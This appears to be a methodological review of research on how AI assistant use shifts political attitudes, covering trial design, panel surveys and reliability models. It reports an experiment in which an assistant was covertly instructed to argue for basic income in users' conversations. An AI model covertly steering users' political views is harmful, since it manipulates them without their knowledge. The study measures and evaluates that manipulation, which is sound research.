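The researchers treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as a yes-or-no vote, to express the covert effect of 0.034 SD and the open conversation's 0.36 SD in more familiar terms. The covert assistant shifted support by 1 percentage point (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation by 21 points. The researchers also asked one basic-income question in each of seven weekly surveys, and detected no effect in any of them and no clear growth over time.

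The main covert result had a one-sided p-value of 0.025. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a stricter threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims about AI. It allows a looser threshold for pre-registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group, which this trial had.

Low exposure explains part of the gap between the covert and open effects. Among people who answered the final survey, assignment to the covert assistant raised the share who had at least one conversation arguing the intended side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the covert effect of 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives the complier effect, which the researchers report as 0.068 SD, with a confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.136. They did not divide by the 60% who encountered any mention of basic income, because some mentions did not argue the intended side. Even the people who had such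 a conversation because of their assignment moved only about a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation.

The arguments were also short. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. The researchers had predicted how many openings each person would offer from their conversations in the first four weeks. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the lowest third, but their views did not change more. This is only weak evidence that repetition doesn't matter, since the two groups differed by about one brief conversation.

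The tenfold difference between the two effects may partly reflect timing. Participants answered the questions immediately after the open conversation, but the last covert mention might have been weeks before the final survey. The covert group differed from the others by 0.099 SD among people whose conversations gave the assistant an opening to mention basic income in the 24 hours before that survey, and by 0.059 SD among those with an opening in the previous seven days. The researchers do not treat these estimates as causal, because the subgroups depend on how people used the platform during the experiment. But one would expect this pattern if much of the influence was short-lived.

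The researchers planned a second final survey four weeks later, which could have shown how much of each effect remained, but they cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. As a result, the much larger effect of the open conversation was not followed up either, and the experiment provides no evidence that either kind of persuasion changed attitudes to basic income for more than a short time.

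Some users became suspicious. Compared with the control group, people with the covert assistant agreed more that the platform was trying to persuade them, by 0.13 SD, and that it felt biased, by 0.12 SD. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they had used and trusted it about as much. Participants had learned before joining that they might encounter persuasive information, which could have made them more watchful than ordinary users. Researchers who alter an assistant should ask participants at the end whether they noticed anything, because people who spot an agenda may resist it or guess what the survey is for.

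The trial is good evidence against the fear that a company could move opinion a long way in two months by adding a discreet instruction about a single issue. It doesn't test the effect of a general slant that a model acquires in training, which might affect its answers on hundreds of topics without any instruction. It also doesn't show the effect of using AI compared with not using it, because every group used a chatbot.

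### When every group uses AI

Many sustained-use trials have this limitation, and it is easy to overlook when a graph shows all the groups changing together. If the separate influences simply add up, the average change in a group that uses version A of an assistant is:

change in group A = effect of using AI + effect of version A's particular features + effect of everything else

"Everything else" includes the season, the news and the experience of answering the survey repeatedly. The change in group B includes the same effect of using AI and the same "everything else", so subtracting one group's change from the other's removes both and leaves only the difference between the two versions. One group's change on its own keeps the effect of using AI but mixes it with everything else.

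Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this problem in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, which reports a trial that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, with GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of the participant's choice. Across the groups, people became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The researchers note that without a group that didn't use a chatbot, holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. Nearly half the participants had already been using ChatGPT at least a few times a week, so the trial was not their first encounter with AI either.

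Two other results from this trial need caution. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but the researchers did not assign the amount of time, and lonely people may chat more. The voice groups did better than the text group on several outcomes when the researchers held daily minutes constant. But voice itself increased use, from an average of 4.35 minutes a day in the text group to 5.56 in the neutral-voice group and 6.16 in the expressive-voice group. Someone who chats for six minutes a day is therefore keener than most of the text group but about average for the expressive-voice group. Holding minutes constant compares these different kinds of people, which loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

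Shi and colleagues' study of confiding preferences uses the same trial. It has the same 981 participants and conversation topics, and it refers readers to the earlier paper for the other outcomes. The two papers should therefore count as one trial.

Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues, and separately whether they would choose a human. Overall, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The change in the share choosing AI depended on the assigned topic:

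| Conversation topics | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 |
| Participants' own choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 |

The difference of 12.8 points between the two groups is much better evidence of an effect of AI than the rise of 11.6 points alone, which could have had other causes. News coverage of chatbots during that month, for example, might have made everyone readier to confide in one, but it would have affected the non-personal group as well, and that group hardly changed. The difference therefore suggests that the personal content of the conversations shifted people's preferences. The group that chose its own topics, which is closer to everyday use, moved too, by 10.7 points relative to the non-personal group.

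The table shows that the groups differed before the study, when 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen AI, against 20.2% of the non-personal group. With around 330 people in each, chance would produce a gap this large well under 1% of the time. The analysis covers only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, partly because the researchers excluded those who missed tasks or surveys. Excluding people for what they do after assignment can make random groups unequal, and that may have happened here. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences and still found a clear difference between the groups, so the finding probably holds, but its size is less certain than the table suggests.

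In a five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, participants in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot with each session and rated it as more competent and more useful. They also became more accepting of people sharing intimate information with AI. Personalisation did not speed up the changes in closeness, competence or usefulness.

Differences between the groups are stronger evidence than these shared changes. Participants whose chatbot drew on a survey they had filled in beforehand ended up about 0.3 SD more comfortable asking human experts for advice than the group without personalisation. The researchers also report that the other two groups became less comfortable asking people for advice over the five days. That would again be a change within groups, and talking to an AI is only one possible cause.

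Adding a group without AI would solve the problem, provided that its members answer the same surveys for the same pay and spend the same time on a comparable activity. That activity affects what the trial estimates. If the comparison group in the MIT trial had written about the same personal topics in a diary, researchers could have separated the effect of discussing them with an AI from the effect of thinking about them every day. To study both a feature and AI use in general, researchers could use three groups: one without AI, one with an ordinary assistant and one with the altered assistant.

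### When the assistant changes during the study

Unlike a pill, an assistant may change during a trial. Its developer may replace the model, add a feature or change how it responds to political questions. If all groups get the update on the same day, the comparison between them is still fair, but the result reflects a mixture of two versions. The problem is worse if the update reaches only one group, or if people join at different times and so spend different amounts of time with each version.

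Different models can also have different effects. Before their main trial, Velez and colleagues randomly assigned people to a single persuasive conversation with one of two models. DeepSeek V3.2 moved attitudes to basic income by 0.56 SD and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82 SD, relative to a conversation on another topic. In the main trial, participants could switch freely between the same two models. This was realistic, but comparing the models within that trial would partly reflect which participants chose each model.

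*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists pinning model versions, or using one version for the whole study, among its suggested safeguards. This works for a study of a few weeks on the researchers' own platform. In a year-long study, it would leave participants with an increasingly outdated assistant and good reason to use a different one. Researchers running a long study should probably let the assistant change and track its answers. They could ask it the same questions every week, including the attitude questions from their survey, and record what it says. If its answers about basic income became more favourable in month five, they would at least know when to look for a shift in users' attitudes.

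An assistant that remembers earlier conversations also becomes a slightly different treatment for each user, and the differences grow. Memory is hard to test by itself. In the DeepMind trial, people whose chatbot had a memory reported being less inclined to follow its advice after the first session, when it had nothing to remember yet. The researchers suggest that the chatbot's additional instructions on how to personalise its answers may have been the cause. A cleaner test would give both groups' chatbots the same instructions and keep the memory empty in one group.

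Participants may also use other assistants. In a trial that gives or withholds access, this shrinks the difference between the groups. If 90% of the access group and 50% of the comparison group use some assistant, a true effect of 0.10 SD appears as an intention-to-treat effect of 0.04 SD. In a trial that alters an assistant, outside use can expose people to the opposite argument. Akbulut and colleagues' results held when they adjusted for use of other AI systems. This check is useful but incomplete, because the assignment may affect outside use. Someone who finds the study's chatbot biased may turn to another, and adjusting for that choice creates the same problem as adjusting for minutes of use in the MIT trial.

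Researchers can deal with these problems only if they have records. They should log:

- the time and length of each session, and the model version that produced each answer
- the hidden instructions, settings and memory contents in force at the time, with the date of every change
- new features and interruptions to the service, and which groups they affected
- whether a conversation touched on any of the study's topics, who raised it and which side the assistant took
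- use of other assistants, with browser records where participants agree to them and short survey questions where they don't

Researchers also need to decide in advance what will count as exposure. Velez and colleagues fixed the rules of their automatic classifier before it scored any messages. If they had waited until afterwards to decide whether exposure meant any mention of basic income or an argument for the assigned side, they could have picked the definition that gave the complier effect they preferred.

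## Using panel surveys when AI use is not randomised

A panel survey can follow thousands of people for years, including the daily users whom an encouragement trial leaves out. But these people chose whether to use AI, and their reasons for that choice may also affect their political views or values.

### What following the same people adds

A single survey shows only whether users and non-users differ. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) relates AI use to views of AI in one wave of Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. It notes that such data cannot show whether AI affects attitudes or attitudes affect who takes up AI.

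Repeated surveys of different people show how averages change, but they can mislead when researchers split the samples by AI use. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two US surveys, from spring and summer 2026. The share of heavy AI users who expected AI to be good for the country rose from 23% to 29%, while the share of non-users who expected it to be bad rose from 46% to 54%. Using AI may have improved people's views of it, and avoiding it may have worsened them. But both percentages could also have risen without anyone changing their mind, if some heavy users who disliked AI stopped using it. The surveys grouped people by their use in the past month, and between the two surveys the heavy group shrank from 546 to 483 people while the non-users grew from 195 to 253.

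A panel avoids this problem because researchers can analyse people by the group they started in. It also gives more precise estimates of change. In the Annenberg surveys, 1,241 people answered both times. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose by 11.8 percentage points between the two full samples, with a confidence interval from 6.9 to 16.6. Comparing each person's two answers gave a rise of 12.5 points, with an interval from 9.0 to 16.1. This interval is narrower because lasting differences between people cancel out.

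### Who uses AI, and how that can look like an effect

In the Gallup Workforce Panel, which repeatedly surveys US workers, AI use depends strongly on people's circumstances. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, report that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The gap was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for education, and it reversed when they also controlled for occupation and industry.

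An earlier version of the paper, with data up to the end of 2025, shows the size of these changes. Democrats were 4.8 points more likely to be frequent users before any adjustment for personal characteristics, and 0.8 points more likely after adjustment for education. With the full set of controls, they were 2.1 points less likely. Education matters so much because 57% of the Democrats' responses came from college graduates, compared with 30% of the Republicans'.

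The same sorting could make AI appear to change people's politics. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 graduates and 1,000 non-graduates, 60% of the graduates are Democrats and 40% use AI often, while 40% of the non-graduates are Democrats and 20% use AI often. AI has not changed anyone's party, and within each group party is unrelated to AI use. Of the 600 frequent users, 320 are Democrats, or 53%. Of the other 1,400 people, 680 are Democrats, or 49%. A researcher who didn't account for education could mistake this gap of almost five points for an effect of AI.

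Following these people over time would not fully solve the problem. If graduates moved 0.10 SD to the left over the next year for reasons unrelated to AI, and non-graduates did not move, frequent users would move 0.067 SD on average and everyone else 0.043 SD. The difference of 0.024 SD would look like an effect of AI use. It is not much smaller than the 0.034 SD effect that *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports for eight weeks of hidden persuasion.

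Researchers can reduce this bias by allowing each education and occupation group its own trend. They should use people's education and occupation at the start, because using AI may help someone get a new job, and adjusting for that job could remove part of AI's effect. Some relevant differences will probably remain. *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions* (Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) found that US users were also more open to experience than non-users. More open people may also be readier to revise their opinions, and many surveys don't measure openness.

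### Fixed effects

A fixed-effects analysis compares each person with themselves at other times:

answer = person's lasting level + change shared by everyone + effect per unit of AI use × AI use + everything else

*y*ᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + β*x*ᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here *i* is the person, *t* the wave, *y* the answer and *x* the amount of AI use. With two waves, the analysis relates the change in people's answers to the change in their use. If the answers of people who added two days of use a week moved 0.06 points further than those of people whose use stayed the same, β is 0.03 points per extra day of weekly use.

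The term αᵢ absorbs every stable influence on a person's answers, including unmeasured ones such as upbringing. For this reason, *The influence of Political trust on the acceptance of Violence* (2025) uses the method to relate changes in people's political trust to changes in their tolerance of violence.

The key assumptions are that nothing else that changes over time affects both AI use and the attitude, and that earlier attitudes do not affect later use. A new job can violate the first assumption. Someone who joins a technology company may start using AI every day and also acquire more liberal colleagues, whose influence would then be mistaken for an effect of AI. A useful check is to test whether increases in AI use are associated with earlier changes in attitudes. An increase in use cannot have caused a change that came before it, so such an association suggests that at least one of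 the assumptions is wrong.

People whose AI use stays constant also provide no information about β in a fixed-effects model. This includes people who have used an assistant daily since 2023, even though any slow drift in preferences would have had the most time to affect them.

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 140,000 prompts from 52 people who donated their chat histories. In messages about subjective personal matters, the odds that a person asked the AI for a judgement, a decision or ready-made wording, rather than for help working things out, rose by 40% a year. Because the analysis compared people with themselves, the rise was not due to different people supplying the later messages. But the assistants also changed over those years, and newer models may have encouraged such requests.

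### Difference-in-differences

When some people take up AI between two waves and others don't, researchers can compare how far each group moved:

effect = change among adopters − change among non-adopters

δ = (Ȳ_A,after − Ȳ_A,before) − (Ȳ_N,after − Ȳ_N,before)

Ȳ is a group's average answer, and A and N stand for adopters and non-adopters. The Annenberg figures show why the non-adopters matter. Opposition to local data centres rose from 48% to 60% among heavy AI users and from 53% to 64% among non-users, so the difference in changes was only about one point. The heavy users' figures alone might have suggested that using AI turned people against the centres. This is only an illustration, because a proper analysis would keep people in their spring groups.

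The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that adopters' attitudes would have changed as much as non-adopters' if they had not taken up AI. Researchers can check whether the two groups changed by similar amounts over several survey waves before adoption. Even if they did, the method can mislead when people adopt AI around the time of a life change, such as starting university, that would have changed their views anyway.

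Estimates can also be wrong when people start using AI at different times. Suppose using AI moves an attitude by 0.05 SD every year. If researchers compare people who start this year with people who started last year, both groups move by 0.05 SD and the estimated effect is zero. Researchers should instead compare new users with people who have not yet started.

A service interruption might offer a fairer comparison, because users do not choose when it happens. Researchers could compare people who rely on the affected assistant with people who rely on another one, before and after the interruption. They would again have to assume parallel trends, and also that the interruption reduced people's AI use, which it may not if they switch to another assistant. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 76.5% of 408 ChatGPT users also used another AI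 service more than once a month. A few hours without an assistant, like a short deactivation trial, can reveal only influences that fade quickly.

### The random-intercept cross-lagged panel model

Cross-lagged models address which came first by testing whether AI use at one wave predicts attitudes at the next, and whether attitudes predict later use. In the standard version, lasting differences between people can look like changes within them. *Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?*, a four-wave study of Chinese undergraduates, explains that students who always rely heavily on AI may also always be less confident writers, even if neither reliance nor confidence affects the other.

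The random-intercept version needs at least three waves. It first divides each measurement into three parts:

measurement = average of everyone at that wave + person's lasting difference from the average + person's deviation at that wave

*x*ᵢₜ = μₜ + Bᵢ + *w*ᵢₜ

It does the same for the attitude *y*, and then uses only the deviations to predict the next wave:

*w*ʸᵢₜ = *a* × *w*ʸᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + *b* × *w*ˣᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + *u*ᵢₜ

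The coefficient *a* measures how much of a deviation in attitude carries over to the next wave. The coefficient *b* indicates whether unusually high AI use predicts a later deviation in attitude, and *u* is the unexplained remainder. A matching equation predicts AI use. Someone who normally uses AI three days a week but used it five days at wave 2 has a deviation of +2. If people with such deviations tend to support a policy more than they usually do at wave 3, *b* is positive.

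Removing lasting differences between people can change the results substantially. In *Dynamic development of psychological resources among parents and primary caregivers*, the standard model gave coefficients of 0.14 to 0.18 between resilience and personal growth initiative. When random intercepts were added to separate out lasting differences, the coefficients fell to between 0.07 and 0.11, and two of the four were no longer statistically significant. In *The dynamic relationships among AI-assisted formative assessment in music teaching, feedback literacy*, lasting differences between students accounted for 38% to 47% of the variance in the three measures.

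Researchers studying AI and political views could follow *Re-assessing the Dynamics of News Use and Trust*, which surveyed 1,294 people four times around the 2022 French election. It found that trust led to more use of one right-wing alternative channel, while using more traditional sources led people to trust them more. The direction of influence could also differ between AI assistants, or between using one for code and for political news.

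The model assumes that nothing else that changes over time affects both AI use and later attitudes, that lasting differences between people stay fixed, and that the gap between waves suits the speed of the effect. If waves are six months apart, the model could miss an influence that fades within two weeks. It could also miss a slow drift. For example, someone might use AI six days a week at every wave while their support for a policy climbs from 3.0 to 3.3. Apart from general trends, their AI use never deviates from its usual level, so the model cannot attribute the climb to AI.

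### Did ChatGPT polarise political discussion on Reddit?

No panel study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have related individuals' own AI use to their later political or moral attitudes. The nearest is *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026), which follows 334,002 users of Reddit's largest political forum. It scores their comments from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), based on phrases that each side used in Congress. It then compares the three months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the three months after, using the same months a year earlier as a baseline.

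They estimate that liberal authors became 0.0030 more liberal and conservative authors 0.0026 more conservative, and conclude that ChatGPT intensified polarisation. Their coefficients imply the following averages, relative to autumn 2021:

| Period | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2021 | 0 | 0 |
| Winter 2021–22 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| Autumn 2022, before ChatGPT | +0.0043 | −0.0020 |
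| Winter 2022–23, after ChatGPT | +0.0042 | −0.0023 |

Both groups barely moved after ChatGPT's release. Nearly all of the estimated effect comes from the comparison year, when both groups moved towards the centre. The likely reason is regression to the mean. The researchers classified authors as liberal or conservative from comments posted between June and the start of December 2021, which includes all of that autumn. Some authors would have been put in a group because they happened to use more partisan phrases than usual in those months, and their later comments would then have looked more moderate.

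The results for less active authors fit this explanation. An average of a few comments contains more random error, so these authors should have moved further towards the centre in the comparison year, and they did, by 0.0084 and 0.0073. The researchers instead see the larger effect among these authors as a sign of ChatGPT use in this group.

The researchers found no trend before the release and an abrupt change after it. But the period they used to classify authors ended at almost the same point in the calendar as ChatGPT's release, so regression to the mean would also begin abruptly then. They also tried earlier, fictitious release dates and found no polarisation, which helps to rule out causes such as the midterm elections. Classifying authors from comments outside all four periods would be a better test for regression to the mean.

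Even a sound comparison would not have shown what the commenters believed. The researchers inferred who used ChatGPT from the style of their comments. If ChatGPT writes someone's reply, the reply may be more partisan even though the person's views have not changed.

### Panels that now record AI use

The American Trends Panel is probably the most promising source because it covers many political subjects besides AI. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 panel members about AI, including their use of chatbots. Researchers could relate these answers to changes in the same people's views on policy.

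Other surveys are narrower. The Weidenbaum Center's *Where Americans get and trust political information* measures reliance on chatbots for political information, which is closer to the relevant exposure than general AI use, but researchers would first need to check how many people answered more than one wave. IWM Tübingen's *AI Trends_Wave6* is the last questionnaire in a six-wave US study with detailed questions about AI but no section on politics. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* followed Japanese adults for six months, and *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed adults in four Western countries for a year.

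| Panel or study | People and waves | AI measures | Subjects other than AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Trends Panel, Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults in the February 2026 wave | Chatbot use, views of AI | Political ideology and policy views, in other waves |
| Gallup Workforce Panel, Bloom and Makridis | About 20,000 US adults per wave; AI questions quarterly since spring 2025 | Use at work, expected job loss | Party affiliation |
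| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,241 US adults in both 2026 waves | Use, expected impact, regulation, data centres | Party identification |
| Angrisani and colleagues | 12,224 US residents; two waves over a year | Awareness, use, perceptions | Political leaning |
| Weidenbaum Center | 2,954 Americans in wave 7, October 2025 | Reliance on chatbots for political information | Use of and trust in other media |
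| IWM Tübingen | US users and people open to using AI; six waves | Frequency, tasks, views of AI | Personality |
| Japanese cohort | 3,533 adults over six months | ChatGPT use by purpose | Well-being, loneliness |
| Four-country companionship study | More than 2,000 adults over 12 months | Social chatbot use | Loneliness, social connection |

Party identification is a poor outcome for detecting small effects because a person's views on welfare or immigration could shift noticeably without the person changing party.

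### Errors in reported AI use

All three analyses depend on knowing how much people use AI, and most panels measure this by asking them. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) found that people's reports of their digital media use correlate only moderately with logs of that use.

Random error in reported use does more damage when researchers analyse changes. In the Annenberg panel, the correlation between people's two reports of AI use was 0.66. Suppose the reliability of each report is 0.80 and the errors are independent. In a single survey, error would shrink the estimated effect of AI use to 80% of its true size. In a two-wave fixed-effects analysis, the remaining share is:

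(reliability − correlation between waves) / (1 − correlation between waves) = (0.80 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) = 0.41

Because most people's AI use is fairly stable, subtracting one report of use from the other removes much of the real variation but keeps the errors from both reports. A true effect of 0.10 SD would therefore appear as about 0.04 SD.

People also misjudge what they use AI for. Only 12 of the 52 people in the study by Cheng and colleagues correctly named their most frequent type of personal request. Asking the AI to make a decision was the most common type in their chat histories but ranked third in their own reports. Some of the mismatch may come from how people understood the categories, but a survey could still miss much of the use that seems most likely to influence someone's views.

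In a small master's thesis, *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, Voncken (2025) found that self-reports and logs showed broadly similar amounts of ChatGPT use but different patterns of use, with far more one-line prompts in the logs. The comparison involved two groups of 24 and did not link each person's answers to their own logs, so it provides little evidence of how accurately individuals report their use.

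With linked logs, researchers could see when and how often someone discussed a policy, and what the assistant replied. They need to collect the replies at the time, because assistants change often and nobody can later reconstruct what one would have said in an earlier month (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Browsing records are less informative about conversations, but they can reveal exposure that people may not think of as using AI. In a month of browsing data from 900 US adults, Pew Research Center (2025) found that about six in ten had visited a search page with an AI-generated summary.

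Usage logs are also incomplete. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* covers 900 of 1,254 survey respondents, because the rest had left the panel, withheld consent or been inactive in the month studied. A ChatGPT export omits conversations with other assistants. Researchers should therefore ask all respondents about their AI use, and compare those who share logs with those who don't.

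### What observational panels are good for

Panels can identify effects worth testing in a trial. In the four-country companionship study, increased social chatbot use predicted increased loneliness, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The researchers urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. The deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which a break from AI reduced loneliness, makes it more plausible that AI use affects loneliness. However, its participants mostly used assistants for practical tasks, so it did not test the same kind of use.

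Panels can also put limits on the size of an effect if researchers state how much bias they consider plausible. Suppose a two-wave fixed-effects analysis gives a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.05 SD, and the researchers think other influences could have shifted the estimate by up to 0.04 SD in either direction. Allowing for this widens the range to −0.03 to 0.09 SD. If error in reported use has also shrunk the estimate to 41% of the true effect, dividing both limits by 0.41 gives a range of −0.07 to 0.22 SD. The direction of the effect is then unknown, but an effect of 0.40 SD is implausible.

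Panels show how strongly people's earlier and later answers correlate, which helps researchers decide how large a trial should be. In the Annenberg panel, the correlation over about four months was 0.55 for views on local data centres and 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country. If a trial's outcome correlates at 0.55 with the first answer, adjusting for that answer removes about 30% of its variance (0.55² ≈ 0.30), so the trial needs about 30% fewer participants. With three or more waves, researchers can use a quasi-simplex model to separate random error from real change.

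## Separating real change from random error in repeated answers

Two waves are not enough for this. Suppose people answer a question about basic income in January and again in June, and the two sets of answers correlate at 0.60. If nobody's true score changed, random error explains the whole shortfall from 1, and the question has a reliability of 0.60. If the question contains no random error, its reliability is 1 and real change explains the whole shortfall. A reliability of 0.80 with a stability of 0.75 fits just as well, because a question that is equally reliable both times gives

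correlation between two waves = reliability × stability

and 0.80 × 0.75 is also 0.60. A larger sample would measure the 0.60 more precisely without showing which explanation is right. As Alwin points out, researchers with two waves can estimate reliability only by assuming that true scores were perfectly stable. A study of AI and attitudes can't assume that, because it is what the study is trying to find out.

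### Heise's three-wave solution

Random error lowers the correlation between any two waves by the same proportion, whether they are one month apart or twelve. Real change builds up, so the first and third waves should correlate less than neighbouring waves do. In 1969 the sociologist David Heise used this difference to estimate reliability and stability separately. If r is an observed correlation, s is stability and ρ is a reliability that stays the same at every wave, then:

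r₁₂ = ρ × s₁₂

r₂₃ = ρ × s₂₃

r₁₃ = ρ × s₁₂ × s₂₃

The last equation assumes that people's true scores at wave 1 affect those at wave 3 only through wave 2. Multiplying r₁₂ by r₂₃ and dividing by r₁₃ cancels both stabilities:

ρ = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

s₁₂ = r₁₃ / r₂₃ and s₂₃ = r₁₃ / r₁₂

If answers correlate at 0.60 between neighbouring waves and 0.50 between waves 1 and 3, reliability is 0.60 × 0.60 / 0.50 = 0.72, and stability from one wave to the next is 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83. If all three correlations are 0.60, reliability is 0.60 and stability is 1. People still give different answers from wave to wave, but their answers differ no more after two intervals than after one, so no real change has built up.

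*Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items* (Hout and Hastings, 2012) applied the model to 265 items from the US General Social Survey, which interviewed the same people in 2006, 2008 and 2010. Median reliability was 0.92 for facts such as education, 0.71 for beliefs and values, and 0.66 for attitudes. Beliefs and values were much more stable than reliable, and very few had a stability below 0.80 over two years. So when someone's answer on these subjects changes, random error is usually the more likely explanation. Questions about race had a median reliability of only 0.49. Hout and Hastings suggest that Barack Obama's candidacy may have changed what some of these questions meant to people, which would be a failure of measurement invariance rather than random error.

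Stability describes people's positions relative to each other, so it does not fall when everyone's views shift by the same amount. Between 2006 and 2010, the share of people with hardly any confidence in banks and financial institutions rose from 15% to 42%. The average stability was still 0.72, because people who had been more confident than others mostly remained so. If an assistant moved all its users 0.10 SD towards a policy, researchers using Heise's model would find no change. They would need a comparison group to detect the shift.

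### How fragile the estimates are

Heise's formula for reliability divides by the correlation between the first and last waves, so it can give impossibly high estimates when that correlation is small. Hout and Hastings got a reliability of 10.0 for confidence in the people running the executive branch, although the maximum is 1. A new president had taken office between the second and third waves, and people's answers in 2010 were almost unrelated to their answers in 2006.

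Sampling error also affects the reliability estimate. With 200 people, chance can easily move a correlation of 0.50 by 0.05. If the correlation between waves 1 and 3 were 0.45 and the others stayed at 0.60, the estimated reliability would be 0.80 instead of 0.72, and if it were 0.55, the estimate would be 0.65.

*Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* (1999) tested the model on real and simulated data and found that even minor departures from the assumed process of change can bias the reliability estimate considerably. Suppose the true figures are again 0.72 for reliability and 0.83 for stability, but some people have returned to their original view by wave 3, so that true scores at waves 1 and 3 correlate at 0.75 instead of 0.69. The observed correlation is then 0.54, and the formula gives a reliability of 0.67 and a stability of 0.90, because it counts some real but temporary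 changes as random error. This could easily happen in a study of AI, where an assistant's influence may fade between waves.

In 1970, David and James Wiley replaced Heise's assumption of equal reliability with an assumption of equal error variance. They argued that error belongs to the question and not to the people answering it. Their version uses variances (V) and covariances (C), which keep the original units of the scale:

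true-score variance at wave 2 = C₁₂ × C₂₃ / C₁₃

error variance = V₂ − true-score variance at wave 2

reliability at wave t = (Vₜ − error variance) / Vₜ

Suppose the variance of answers is 1.00 at waves 1 and 2 and rises to 1.21 at wave 3. Covariances of 0.60 between waves 1 and 2, 0.66 between waves 2 and 3, and 0.55 between waves 1 and 3 give the same correlations as before. The true-score variance at wave 2 is 0.60 × 0.66 / 0.55 = 0.72, which leaves an error variance of 0.28. If error variance is the same at every wave, reliability is 0.72 at the first two waves and 0.77 at the third. Heise's version gives 0.72 at all three, and the two versions always give the same reliability at wave 2.

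The spread of answers would widen if an assistant polarised its users, but it would also widen if users began answering more carelessly. The Wileys' version assumes that all the extra spread is real change. Alwin objects that error variance depends on the people answering as well as on the question, but considers the assumption most plausible for attitudes, because their true variance tends to stay about the same.

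Three waves provide just enough information to estimate the quasi-simplex model, but not to test it. Cernat, Lugtig and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing and relaxing assumptions in quasi-simplex models*, therefore used five waves at a time from the British Household Panel Survey. Across 22 tests (11 measures in two periods), the best model never let the error variance change over time. In four tests, it let errors in neighbouring waves correlate, as they would if people remembered an earlier answer and repeated it. This lowered the estimated reliability by 0.04 to 0.11 and raised the estimated stability by 0.03 to 0.06.

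Equal error variance therefore seems a reasonable assumption for ordinary survey questions. Memory of earlier answers is probably a bigger concern in AI trials, because some question people weekly or even daily, while the British survey was annual.

More survey waves do not guarantee a usable reliability estimate. In *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures*, Antoun and Cernat (2026) fitted 291 five-wave models to household panels from seven countries. 49 of the models either produced no solution or gave a negative variance, which is impossible, so the researchers had to estimate them another way. Predicted reliability was about 0.94 for factual questions and 0.77 for self-assessments such as satisfaction with work. Satisfaction questions with ten-point scales had a reliability of about 0.81, versus 0.75 for shorter scales. The scales also differed by country,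 so scale length may not explain the whole difference, but a longer scale is easy to try in a pilot study.

In a trial, researchers should estimate reliability from the comparison group or from survey waves before the trial begins. Otherwise, the assistant's effects could distort the estimate.

### Settled dispositions and active updating

When people do change an answer, a third wave also shows whether they tend to keep the new one. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two models. In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed baseline, U, and departs from it only temporarily:

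answer at wave t = U + temporary influences and error at wave t

In the active updating model, people start from their previous answer, so a change carries forward:

answer at wave t = answer at wave t − 1 + new influences at wave t

Someone who answered 2 and then 4 should next give an answer of about 3 under settled dispositions, and about 4 under active updating. Kiley and Vaisey estimate how much weight, φ, the more recent answer deserves:

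expected answer at wave 3 = α + β × [φ × answer at wave 2 + (1 − φ) × answer at wave 1]

If φ is 0.5, the two earlier answers are equally informative about the third, as the settled dispositions model predicts. A φ closer to 1 is evidence of updating. The other coefficient, β, measures how well the earlier answers predict the third.

φ is exactly 0.50 in the example where all three correlations are 0.60, and 0.68 in the example where they are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.50. The true scores in the second example follow Heise's model, in which wave 3 depends only on wave 2, so φ would be 1 without random error. Random error pulls φ towards 0.5, so noisy questions can make people's views look more settled than they are.

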